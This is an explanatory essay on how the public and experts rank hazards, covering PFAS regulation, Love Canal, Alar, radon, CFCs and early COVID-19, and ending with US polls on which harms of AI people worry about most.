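American law made the silence easier to keep. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA before they made a new chemical, but it presumed that the about 65,000 chemicals already on the market, including the PFAS then in use, were safe. The EPA could generally order tests on one of these only after finding reason to think it might be dangerous, which is hard to do without tests. The act did require companies to report evidence of substantial risk, so regulators depended on manufacturers to disclose it.

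Congress strengthened the law in 2016. Even if the EPA met every new deadline, it would need an estimated 1,500 years to review the existing chemicals, according to Legal Planet.

Regulating one chemical at a time also let companies swap a harmful chemical for a similar one, a practice called regrettable substitution. 3M stopped making PFOS by the end of 2002, and eight manufacturers agreed with the EPA to phase out PFOA by the end of 2015. Many of the replacements were PFAS with shorter carbon chains. Dosunmu and colleagues report that these tend to build up less in the body and to be less toxic. But many of them persist in the environment and travel through water as the old ones did, and manufacturers often need to use more to get the same effect.

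Each time a company replaced one PFAS with another, regulators had to start over. DuPont replaced PFOA with a chemical sold as GenX. In 2017, people around Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in their drinking water. The EPA set a limit for it in 2024 and proposed removing the limit in 2026.

The European Union has a stricter rule on paper, "no data, no market." But most PFAS remain unregistered under its main chemicals law, and manufacturers don't always have to test them, according to *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'* (Huppe, 2026), an article on EU auditors' findings. A restriction takes about five years on average, which gives companies time to switch to a similar chemical. The EU first restricted PFOS in 2006, but it was 2023 before five countries proposed restricting the whole PFAS family.

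### The rules in late 2026

In April 2024 the EPA set the first enforceable national limits on PFAS in American drinking water. The limits are 4 parts per trillion each for PFOA and PFOS and 10 each for GenX and two others, with a further rule for mixtures. One part per trillion is about one drop in 20 Olympic swimming pools. In 2016 the agency had advised a maximum of 70 parts per trillion for PFOA and PFOS, and in 2022 it cut the advised figure for PFOA to 0.004. The binding limit is 1,000 times higher because laboratories can't reliably measure much below 4.

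In May 2026 the EPA proposed to keep the drinking water limits for PFOA and PFOS but let water systems ask for two more years, until 2031, to meet them. A second proposal would drop the other PFAS limits. Neither was final by November 21 (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*). The agency had earlier asked a federal appeals court to strike down those other limits without a full ruling. The court refused in January and heard arguments in the wider case in September (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *PFAS in Drinking Water*). In August, judges upheld the listing of PFOA and PFOS as hazardous substances under the Superfund law, which can make polluters pay for cleanup (Quinn, 2026, *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA's PFAS hazardous designation*).

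The proposed EU restriction covers about 14,000 chemicals, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* reports that the EU chemicals agency's committee on economic effects adopted its final opinion on November 19, 2026, after almost five and a half years of formal evaluation. The committee supports restrictions, and new legislation is due in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). The agency's committees did not evaluate eight groups of uses in detail, including military applications and technical textiles (ECHA, 2026). The EU has already banned several PFAS individually, and in October 2025 it began phasing all PFAS out of firefighting foam.

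### PFAS and fine particles

Fine particles are a good comparison for judging whether attention to PFAS is now in proportion. These specks of pollution, no more than 2.5 micrometers across, come from engines, power plants and fires and cause heart and lung disease. Like PFAS, they are invisible and reach nearly everyone.

In 2024, the EPA estimated that new PFAS limits would prevent nearly 10,000 deaths over several decades, or about 330 a year even if all of them fell within 30 years. The same year, it estimated that a tighter standard for fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 deaths in 2032 alone. The Trump administration tried to revoke the fine-particle standard but failed in court in June 2026, as King (2026) reported in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*.

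A rough calculation for Europe supports the same conclusion. Huppe cites an estimate that health harm from PFAS costs Europe €52 billion to €84 billion a year. If each death is valued at €3.5 million, that is equivalent to 15,000 to 24,000 deaths a year. The European Environment Agency attributed 10 to 16 times as many deaths, 239,000 in the EU in 2022, to fine particles above the level the WHO recommends.

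Both PFAS estimates could be far off. The true burden may be higher, because the EPA counted only exposure through drinking water and the few illnesses with enough data, and most PFAS have hardly any health data. It may also be lower, because some of the best human evidence comes from communities near Parkersburg with unusually high exposure, and the effects at ordinary levels are less certain.

Current death counts also leave out the harm caused by delay. Fine particles fall out of the air within weeks, so air quality improves soon after a country cuts emissions, but PFAS that leak into groundwater now may stay there for generations. Weizman (2026), in *Forever chemicals to cost Europe half a trillion euros by 2050*, reports that a European Commission study put the cost of PFAS pollution in Europe at €440 billion or more by 2050. A complete ban by 2040 could save €110 billion, the Food Packaging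 Forum reported, whereas treating polluted water alone would cost more than €1 trillion, according to The Brussels Times' *'Forever chemicals' pollution may cost EU €440b by 2050*.

Fine particles deserve much more attention than PFAS if judged by deaths. The case for urgent action on PFAS is strongest for stopping new releases and cleaning up badly polluted water supplies, and weaker for removing trace amounts from water.

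## Waste dumps, Alar and radon: public and expert rankings compared

In 1986 the EPA began comparing nearly every environmental problem it might tackle. About 75 of its senior managers and experts ranked 31 problems by the harm they did, and opinion polls covered many of the same problems. Few other cases show so directly where public concern and expert judgment differ.

The staff split into four groups, one each for cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature, and "welfare" losses such as haze and damaged materials. Richard Morgenstern, who directed the project, explained in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) that the groups counted only the harm that remained under existing controls. They ignored how hard each problem would be to fix and whether the risk was voluntary, familiar or fairly shared, so they left out much of what risk surveys measure.

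| Problem | EPA staff | Public, in polls |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air pollution | High | High |
| Pesticides | High | Medium |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Medium |
| Indoor radon | High for health | Low |
| Other indoor air pollution | High for health | Low |
| Global warming | High for nature and welfare | Low |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High |

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of soil and rock and collects in houses. In the EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), the cancer group ranked it joint first, with an estimated 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year, some of them due to radon and smoking together. The group estimated that other indoor pollution, mostly secondhand smoke, caused another 3,500 to 6,500 cancers a year. Abandoned hazardous waste sites ranked eighth, with just over 1,000.

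These figures are rough. The staff studied 35 waste sites and scaled the result up to about 25,000. They ranked pesticide residues third, with about 6,000 cancers a year, by extrapolating from seven chemicals to 200. They counted only about 250 cases from workers' exposure to chemicals, but ranked it level with radon because the count covered four substances and workers may be exposed to more than 20,000. Still, even the lowest estimate for radon is nearly five times the figure for abandoned waste sites.

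In 1987 the EPA was spending several billion dollars on waste cleanup but only several million on indoor air and climate change, Leslie Roberts reported in Science in 1990. EPA staff concluded that the agency's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched the estimated risks. Public opinion shaped those priorities through Congress, which responded to public worries by passing laws that determined what the EPA worked on. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, blamed part of the mismatch on these laws. The dozen or so laws each had their own standards and left the agency little freedom to set priorities by risk.

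Some of the mismatch has reasonable explanations. The EPA had no clear legal authority over indoor air, and other agencies were mainly responsible for consumer products. A problem can also rank low because the government has already spent heavily on it, as with industrial water pollution. Morgenstern didn't think this explained the low ranking of waste sites, where the risk appeared low even without a long history of spending. The staff had not compared how much good a dollar would do in each area, but Morgenstern suspected that the first dollars spent on a neglected problem would do more good than extra dollars spent on a well-funded one.

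### The 1990 review

William Reilly, who took over the EPA in 1989, asked the agency's outside science advisers to check the ranking. The 39 people who worked on *Reducing Risk* (1990) disliked the ranking's categories, which mixed pollutants with sources, such as mining waste, and with the people exposed, such as workers. The health specialists declined to rank problems because they had too little data on exposure. They named four areas where the evidence of high risk was strongest: outdoor air, workplace chemicals, indoor pollution and drinking water. The ecology group put habitat destruction, loss of species, ozone depletion and climate change in its top class, and oil spills and groundwater pollution in its lowest.

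The advisers therefore supported the general pattern more than the exact order. Roberts wrote that hazardous waste again ended up in the middle or at the bottom. Reilly could do little about it quickly. One of his officials estimated that laws, salaries and the wishes of Congress fixed about 95% of the budget.

Novelty doesn't explain why people worried about dumps and not about radon. Morgenstern listed both among the problems that had been discovered or had grown in importance since 1970. Radon also has several of the traits that make up unknown risk, since it is invisible and its effects take years to appear. A more obvious difference is that radon occurs naturally and homeowners can test for it and ventilate their houses, while the chemicals in a dump came from a company and the neighbors had no say.

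### Love Canal and the availability cascade

The most famous American dump was Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled an abandoned waterway with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, covered it with dirt and sold the land to the local board of education for $1. The old canal became the site of a school and a playground, with new houses along its edges. In 1976, after years of heavy rain, it overflowed, and the local press began to report burned children, black sludge and nauseating smells.

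Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, use the case to explain how alarm can reinforce itself. In an availability cascade, people voice a worry, which brings it to mind more easily for others, who then find it more plausible and voice it too. Some join in because they know little about the subject and take their neighbors' worry as evidence, which is often sensible. Others hide their doubts because they don't want to seem callous. People who deliberately try to start a cascade, including activists, companies and officials, are called "availability entrepreneurs." Kuran and Sunstein accept that their campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

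The leading campaigner at Love Canal was Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived nearby. In 1978 she read the newspaper stories, took a petition door to door and became president of the homeowners' association. Officials added to the alarm. The local health department gave residents test figures without explaining them, and in August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to move out temporarily. Gibbs demanded to know what the dump would do to everyone else, and the state soon agreed to move 239 families.

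In early 1980 a panel of scientists appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but it had little influence. That May the New York Times ran a front-page story on a leaked study, commissioned by the Justice Department, that had found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Scientists later discredited the study. Residents also held two EPA officials hostage that May, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. Congress passed the Superfund law later that year and had allocated $13.6 billion to it by 1994.

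Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved that the contamination at Love Canal ever put anyone at significant risk, which is a weaker claim than saying the place was safe. For the follow-up health studies, they rely on a book from the American Council on Science and Health, which chemical companies help fund. The roughly 900 families were also too few for a study to detect a modest rise in a rare disease. The residents had good reasons to worry, since their children's school stood on a chemical dump and the state was telling some of their neighbors to leave.

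The effect on national priorities is harder to defend. Americans still ranked waste sites as the country's worst environmental problem in the late 1980s, but the government could have been right to move those families without that being true.

### Alar on apples

In February 1989 the television program *60 Minutes* told about 40 million viewers that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, was the most potent cause of cancer in the food supply. Alar, the trade name for daminozide, kept apples on the tree longer and improved their color. The program drew on a report by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. NRDC's publicity firm had negotiated an exclusive deal with the producers, according to *An Unhappy Anniversary*, published by the American Council on Science and Health. NRDC wanted shoppers to hear the message from so many outlets that they could not avoid it.

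The plan worked. The actress Meryl Streep campaigned against pesticides in food, and schools stopped serving apples. One caller asked whether apple juice could go down the sink or had to be treated as toxic waste. The price of a box of Red Delicious apples fell from $15.46 in February to $8.29 by June, according to *Chemicals Coat Apples Decades After Alar Scare*. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the cascade also silenced doubters, since no politician wants to tell worried parents to wait for more research.

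Alar was not new, however. The government had approved it for apples in 1968 after a feeding study with only 37 treated rats, a test that would not have been acceptable by the 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's About Apples, and Growers' Attempt to Make Them Redder*. The EPA opened a special review in 1984 because the chemical had caused tumors in animals. By 1986 the baby-food maker Gerber and the juice maker Mott's were refusing treated apples, as NRDC's *All About Alar* recounts. The EPA had proposed a ban but dropped it, and announced a slow phaseout only weeks before the broadcast. After the uproar, the manufacturer, Uniroyal, stopped selling Alar for food in June 1989 and gave up its food registrations in November.

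Much of the concern was about UDMH, which forms when Alar breaks down, for example when a processor heats apples to make juice. UDMH caused lung and blood-vessel tumors in mice and slightly more liver tumors in rats, according to the EPA's *R.E.D. Facts Daminozide* (1993). The agency classified both Alar and UDMH as probable human carcinogens. Critics object that the doses were too high for the tumors to be good evidence about the traces in a child's apple juice. In one study, 80% of the male mice died early because the dose of UDMH was toxic in itself, according to ACSH.

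Estimates of Alar's cancer risk differ by a factor of about sixty. Kuran and Sunstein report that NRDC calculated that about one exposed preschool child in 4,200 would get cancer. The EPA estimated one in 111,000 and later revised this to one in 250,000, which a United Nations panel still thought was too high. The estimates depend on how much apple small children eat, how much of the crop growers treat and how to extrapolate from mice to people. Two months after the broadcast, the EPA raised its estimate of the treated share of the crop to 15%, the Los Angeles Times reported, but maintained that the short-term risk was not significant.

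In *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real* (1996), Negin argued that later studies confirmed the danger and that the media had come to treat a sound warning as a hoax. Negin cited the failure of apple growers' $250 million lawsuit against *60 Minutes*. But the courts held only that the growers had not shown the broadcast to be false, which does not establish that it was true. Negin conceded that viewers had confused a slow, cumulative risk with an immediate one.

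NRDC estimated 4,700 to 6,200 cancers, at a rate of one child in 4,200, which implies roughly 20 to 26 million exposed preschoolers. At the EPA's later rate, 80 to 104 of them would get cancer. By the 1987 estimate, radon was causing 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers every year. So even if NRDC was right, the total number of cancers among those preschoolers would be about what radon caused in a year or less.

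A gradual ban was still reasonable, because a small risk is worth removing when doing so costs little. Growers could mostly do without Alar, and an apple industry leader said in 1990 that losing it was "not a major catastrophe." The panic was more expensive, and growers in Washington State alone lost at least $125 million in six months. The EPA's staff had ranked pesticide residues higher than the public did, which doesn't fit well with the theory that alarm distorts priorities. In this case, alarm drew attention to a problem that the staff considered neglected.

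### Whether regulators need protection from public alarm

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public fear, reactive laws and cautious regulators reinforce one another and lead to large spending on tiny risks. One of his examples was a New Hampshire waste site that was already clean enough for children to safely eat small amounts of dirt there 70 days a year. The government wanted a company to spend about $9.3 million more to raise that to 245 days, although the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer proposed a small, respected group of career officials who would compare risks across agencies and move money to where it would save the most lives.

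Kuran and Sunstein similarly want civil servants to be better insulated from sudden public demands, and they propose peer review, cost-benefit analysis, and a government website where anyone could look up the size of a risk. They argue on moral grounds that ranking risks badly kills people, because money spent on harmless dumps can't be spent on preventing deaths from smoking or poor diet, and those deaths matter just as much even if nobody campaigned to prevent them.

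Experiments also support this side. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports one in which a group of people said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the description was vivid, the amount did not change even though the risk varied tenfold.

Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, argues that experts and the public mean different things by "risk". Experts mean hazard, which is roughly how likely and how severe the harm is. The public also responds to what Sandman calls outrage, which depends on whether people chose the risk, whether it falls on them unfairly, whether they can control it, and whether they trust those in charge. His formula is risk = hazard + outrage. He thinks the public pays too little attention to hazard, but that experts are just as wrong to ignore outrage. For example, secretly putting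 a mild poison in a neighbor's well is wrong even if nobody falls ill.

Paul Slovic, who helped develop the risk surveys of the 1970s, adds that experts' risk figures also reflect value judgments. Between 1950 and 1970, deaths in American coal mining fell per ton of coal but rose per thousand miners, so whether mining became safer depends on the measure. The EPA's cancer group made a similar choice when it ranked problems by total cases rather than by the risk to the most exposed people. Its members noted that the risk to some individuals near waste sites could be very high. A family beside a leaking dump could accept every number in *Unfinished Business* and still have a fair claim to be helped before a larger group at much smaller risk.

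The two sides disagree about some facts that research could settle, such as how many cancers dumps cause, how much UDMH children swallowed and how many lives a given sum would save. They also disagree about values, which more data can't settle, such as whether a death from an imposed risk should count for more than a death from a chosen one, and by how much.

Both sides' proposals have a weakness. Fairness can justify spending several times as much to prevent a death from an imposed risk as from a chosen one, but it can't justify spending as much to remove a small risk as to remove one ten times larger. Insulated experts can still make bad decisions if they lack good information or independence. The doctors who set safe levels for lead relied for decades on a man paid by the lead industry, and Alar stayed on apples for nearly five years after the EPA began its special review.

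The 1990 advisers took a middle position. They wanted money to go to the greatest opportunities for reducing risk, but they accepted that public views of risk reflect values such as justice and equity, and wrote in *Reducing Risk* that science should not be the only basis for policy. Those values could justify cleaning up a dump sooner than its cancer toll alone would warrant. They don't justify neglecting radon, because people who don't know the gas is in their basement haven't agreed to breathe it.

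## CFCs and COVID-19: new hazards that warranted early alarm

Counting the cancers radon causes each year is a fair way to rank it, because the gas has seeped into houses for generations and this year's toll is a good guide to next year's. Ranking hazards by current harm fails when a hazard is growing quickly or its effects appear decades after the cause. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used in spray cans and refrigerators, and COVID-19 were both hazards of this kind. When Americans first worried about each of them, almost nobody in the country had been measurably harmed.

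### Spray cans and the ozone layer

Chemists invented CFCs in the 1930s. Benedick (2005) told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that they were cheap, stable, nontoxic and nonflammable, and that they passed every customary industrial safety test. Nobody had considered what effects they might have thirty miles above the ground.

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gases went. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

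- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can destroy another ozone molecule. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, so a thinner ozone layer leads to more cases of both.

Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would stay in the air for 40 to 150 years. In 1974 the atmosphere held only about five years' worth of world production. If factories kept producing at the same rate, the amount in the air would rise to between 10 and 30 times that level before losses balanced output. The gases also take years to reach the stratosphere, so any damage would keep getting worse for some time after production stopped.

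All of this was calculation, and nobody had measured any loss of ozone. Spray cans were familiar, but the idea that a deodorant could damage the ozone layer was strange. The alarm was strong anyway. According to Sunstein (2008), American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half after heavy media coverage. In June 1975 SC Johnson removed CFCs from its sprays, although an industry executive had urged the company to wait for a longer study rather than act on "emotion." Oregon banned CFC sprays the same month.

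Official bodies were more cautious. The Consumer Product Safety Commission turned down a request for action in July 1975, citing insufficient evidence. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Federal agencies proposed a phaseout the next month anyway, and in March 1978 they banned CFCs in nonessential sprays. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), releases from aerosols had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, so shoppers and manufacturers had made much of the cut before the law required it.

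The cut was also fairly cheap, since manufacturers could switch to other propellants or pumps. CPSC reported that the EPA expected the ban to cost the aerosol industry $169 million to $267 million a year for four years, and thought consumers might save $58 million to $240 million.

Public alarm did much less to reduce the uses of CFCs that people couldn't see. According to the Clinton White House, global production soon began rising again as companies found new applications.

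### A treaty before the proof

Serious negotiations on a treaty to cut CFCs began in late 1986. Benedick, who led the American side, recalled that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. Most governments were indifferent, and an Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone loss was a "rich man's problem."

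The one visible sign of trouble came in 1985, when British scientists reported that ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica was about 40% lower in early spring than it had been in the 1960s. The discovery alarmed people, but it didn't fit the models, and during the talks most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have natural causes.

The ozone loss came as a surprise because it began only after chlorine passed a threshold. Chlorine over Antarctica rose from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone, and then the springtime collapse began. Someone who ranked hazards by measured damage would have put CFCs at the bottom while chlorine tripled. By the late 1980s chlorine had reached 3 parts per billion, and scientists concluded that even holding it there would make the Antarctic loss permanent.

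In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC production by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Six months later an international panel established that ozone had thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and related gases were responsible. Governments then replaced the planned halving with a full phaseout.

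The Montreal Protocol was worth its cost to the United States even on a narrow calculation of national interest. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Cass Sunstein argued that American officials expected health benefits so large that the country would have gained by making the cuts alone. The treaty's actual costs were close to the EPA's estimates, according to *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, from Resources.

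*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated a world without controls, in which production grew by 3% a year. In that simulation, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin more than doubles in the northern summer. *Estimation of Skin and Ocular Damage Avoided in the United States* (Madronich, Lee-Taylor and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the treaty and its amendments will prevent 443 million skin cancers, 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cataracts among people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100. About half of that benefit comes from the amendments. According to UCAR, an American atmospheric research consortium, the 1987 text alone still allowed runaway depletion.

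These totals probably overstate what early action achieved, because they compare the treaty with a world that never responds, and governments would surely have done something once ozone losses became severe. A comparison with a treaty signed ten or twenty years later would be fairer, but there is no comparable estimate for that case. Measurements do give the models some support. According to *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, ultraviolet levels at 17 mostly clean-air sites match the simulation that includes the treaty.

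The ozone layer is recovering slowly. According to NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, the Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, mainly because of unusual weather, but it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been as high as in 2000. Citing a scientific assessment, the agency expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066, 79 years after the treaty.

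Further delay is possible because the treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up as ingredients for other products. Negotiators assumed that about 0.5% would leak. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimated the leakage at about 3.6% for most of these chemicals and calculated that it could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

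### "Worry about the flu instead"

In February 2020 many commentators treated fear of the new coronavirus as a classic error of judgment. Macmillan Learning's *Ripped from the headlines* (2020) suggested that psychology teachers illustrate the availability heuristic by asking students whether the coronavirus or the flu worried them more. An opinion writer in the Anchorage Daily News (2020) explained the fear by recalling earlier scares over Ebola and Zika. A New York Times article on how fear distorts judgment pointed out that only 12 people in the United States had confirmed infections.

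The most telling example is Sunstein, who had developed the theory of availability cascades with Timur Kuran two decades earlier and knew the research on exaggerated fear well. In a Bloomberg Opinion column, he wrote that nobody could yet specify the size of the COVID-19 threat, but that "a lot of people are more scared than they have any reason to be." He blamed probability neglect, the tendency to fix on a frightening outcome and ignore how likely it is.

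The evidence for probability neglect is good. Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 for a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, the medians were $1 and $18, so people did respond to probability when the outcome was less emotional.

But the researchers had told people the odds, which nobody knew in February 2020, as Sunstein himself had written. A writer at UnHerd immediately objected that nobody could call a fear exaggerated without knowing the size of the threat, and argued that it is rational to overreact to an uncertain risk that can multiply.

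Sunstein did limit his claim to "as of now" and to North America and Europe, where flu was indeed infecting far more people. Someone deciding that week whether to visit a friend had little to fear. But he also predicted that the virus, which went on to kill millions of people, would, unless soon contained, cause much more fear than the risk warranted. He advised officials to calm people by telling them that their risk of infection was well below that of flu.

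### How a small hazard overtakes a large one

Suppose a familiar disease infects 100,000 people every day. A new one infects 100 people a day, but that number doubles every five days.

| Day | Familiar disease, new infections | New disease, new infections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 400 |
| 20 | 100,000 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 100,000 | 6,400 |
| 40 | 100,000 | 25,600 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 102,400 |
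| 60 | 100,000 | 409,600 |

For the first month the new disease looks trivial next to the familiar one. It takes the lead on day 50. In general:

time to overtake = doubling time × log₂(size of the gap)

Closing a gap of 1,000 to 1 takes about ten doublings, and closing a gap of 10,000 to 1 takes a little over thirteen, or only 17 more days in this example. The doubling time therefore matters much more than the size of the gap, but the flu comparison included only the gap.

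Deaths are an even later signal than infections. Suppose the familiar disease kills 0.1% of those it infects and the new one kills 1%, in each case 20 days after infection. On day 40, the familiar disease kills 100 people and the new one kills 16, because only 1,600 people caught the new one on day 20. But 256 of the 25,600 people who catch the new disease on day 40 will die, so ranking the two diseases by deaths on day 40 puts them in the wrong order.

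Delay is harmful for the same reason. A measure that can hold new infections at their current level would hold them at 1,600 a day if it started on day 20, but at 25,600 a day if it started on day 40.

The February reports already gave enough data to estimate a rough growth rate. Macmillan Learning quoted a count of more than 20,000 confirmed cases on February 3. KFF Health News' *Coronavirus Highlights Humans' Psychological Shortcomings In Assessing Danger* includes a Reuters report that put the figure at about 60,000 ten days later. A threefold rise in ten days means cases doubled about every six days. Confirmed cases depend on who gets tested and how doctors define a case, so the true rate could have been quite different. But at that pace, 12 infections would have grown to more than a million in a little over three months.

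*The world is increasingly fragile* (2020), a post on the economist's blog The Money Illusion, presented the risk from COVID-19 as negligible. About one American in 40 million had the virus, and a young, healthy person who caught it had perhaps one chance in 1,000 of dying, so the author sarcastically called the resulting risk of one in 40 billion "simply unacceptable." The multiplication is right, but it uses the share of people infected on that day instead of the share who would catch the virus over the coming year. If that share was one in ten, the risk was one in 10,000, four million times higher.

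### When newness deserves weight

Exposure measures how far a hazard has already spread, so it works well for stable hazards but badly for those still changing. Novelty is a useful warning that a hazard may still be changing, because a new hazard has no track record from which to judge its future.

Growth is the most important thing to check, since it is safe to delay action on a small hazard that isn't growing. The next is whether delay would rule out some responses. CFC emissions grew far more slowly than a virus spreads, but the gases stay in the air for decades, and no government could have removed them once the damage became obvious.

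Uncertainty adds to the case for acting because the most likely outcome can differ greatly from the average one. If a new disease has a 90% chance of dying out before it kills anyone and a 10% chance of killing a million people, a planner who considers only the most likely outcome will not prepare, even though the expected toll is 100,000 deaths.

The case for acting early also depends on what it costs. Suppose a hazard would do $10 billion of damage if it grew, and a precaution would prevent half of that. If the precaution costs $100 million, it is worth taking when the chance of growth is above 2%. If it costs $2 billion, the chance has to be above 40%. Replacing the gas in hairspray was much cheaper than closing schools and workplaces, so the same degree of worry could justify the replacement but not the closures.

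Leaded gasoline met most of these conditions in 1925, when only a small part of the country used it and alcohol could have replaced it.

### Alarms that faded

Most new hazards never grow into disasters. In 2014, when an Ebola epidemic in West Africa frightened Americans, Sunstein wrote in *Why Ebola is scarier than it should be* that the toll there was large and growing horrifyingly fast, but that most people in the United States and Europe had nothing to fear but fear itself. He later made much the same case about the coronavirus. He was right about Ebola, which never spread widely in either place.

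In his Ebola column, Sunstein considered how easily the disease spread, noting that Americans already lived with many diseases, including flu and measles, that spread far more easily. In his coronavirus column, he compared only the current chances of infection. Exposure in the United States was tiny in both cases when he wrote, so he could not have used it to predict which disease would spread.

Tracing the contacts of the first few hundred patients can show whether an outbreak will die out or grow, although doctors may miss mild cases and early averages are unreliable. If 100 patients infect an average of half a person each, the next rounds bring 50 cases, then 25, and the outbreak ends at about 200 cases in total. If they infect an average of one and a half people each, the next rounds bring 150 and 225 cases, and the tenth brings almost 5,800.

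False alarms cost money, as apple growers found in 1989, and make the next warning easier to dismiss. By February 2020, Ebola and Zika had become stock examples of exaggerated fears. But an alarm that fades isn't necessarily a mistake. If a minor precaution is worth taking against any hazard with a 5% chance of growing, about 19 in 20 of those precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

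## Which AI harms people say worry them most

Pollsters were asking Americans about AI before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so public worry about AI is much better documented than worry about leaded gasoline or PFAS. Most of the record measures stated concern, which is the easiest kind of attention to inflate.

In June 2026, 52% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). The concerned share rose from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since, except among adults under 30, where it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive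 views in all of them.

If people worried about AI mainly because it was new, the worry should fade as they got used to it, and so far it hasn't. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of Americans call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The share who think it does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in the past year. This is a weak test, though, because AI keeps changing and the rise only returned that share to its 2023 level.

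### How the harms rank

YouGov (2025) asked 1,112 adults in June 2025 how concerned they were about various effects of AI. They were much less concerned about the end of the human race than about more ordinary harms.

| Possible effect of AI | Very concerned |
|---|---|
| Misleading fake video and audio (deepfakes) | 63% |
| More dependence on technology | 50% |
| Less human creativity and drive | 49% |
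| Less face-to-face contact | 46% |
| End of the human race | 16% |

Another 27% were somewhat concerned about human extinction, so it worried a large minority, but few people put it in the top category.

In 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked people what effect AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. The table gives the share who expected a somewhat or very negative effect and the share who expected a somewhat or very positive one, as reported in the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

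| Area | Negative | Positive | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% | Summer |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% | Summer |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% | Summer |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 51% | 12% | Summer |
| Environment | 48% | 15% | Summer |
| Mental health | 48% | 17% | Spring |
| Creative arts | 43% | 22% | Spring |
| Competition with China | 43% | 5% | Spring |
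| Education and skills | 40% | 29% | Summer |
| The economy | 38% | 19% | Spring |
| Household utility costs | 38% | 14% | Spring |
| Government services | 31% | 24% | Spring |
| Medical research | 16% | 57% | Spring |

The center warns against reading this as a single ranking, because it asked about seven areas in February and March and the other six in June and July. But the top three come from the same survey, so they can be ranked against each other.

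None of the 13 areas covers AI escaping human control, so the table doesn't rank that worry. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked about control in a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults, 64% of whom thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

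So loss of human control, which sounds like science fiction, ranked level with job loss, a very ordinary harm. But "human control" is vague. Some people who want it may be thinking of a rogue system, and others of driverless trucks or a customer service line that never connects them to a person. People also didn't have to choose between control and jobs.

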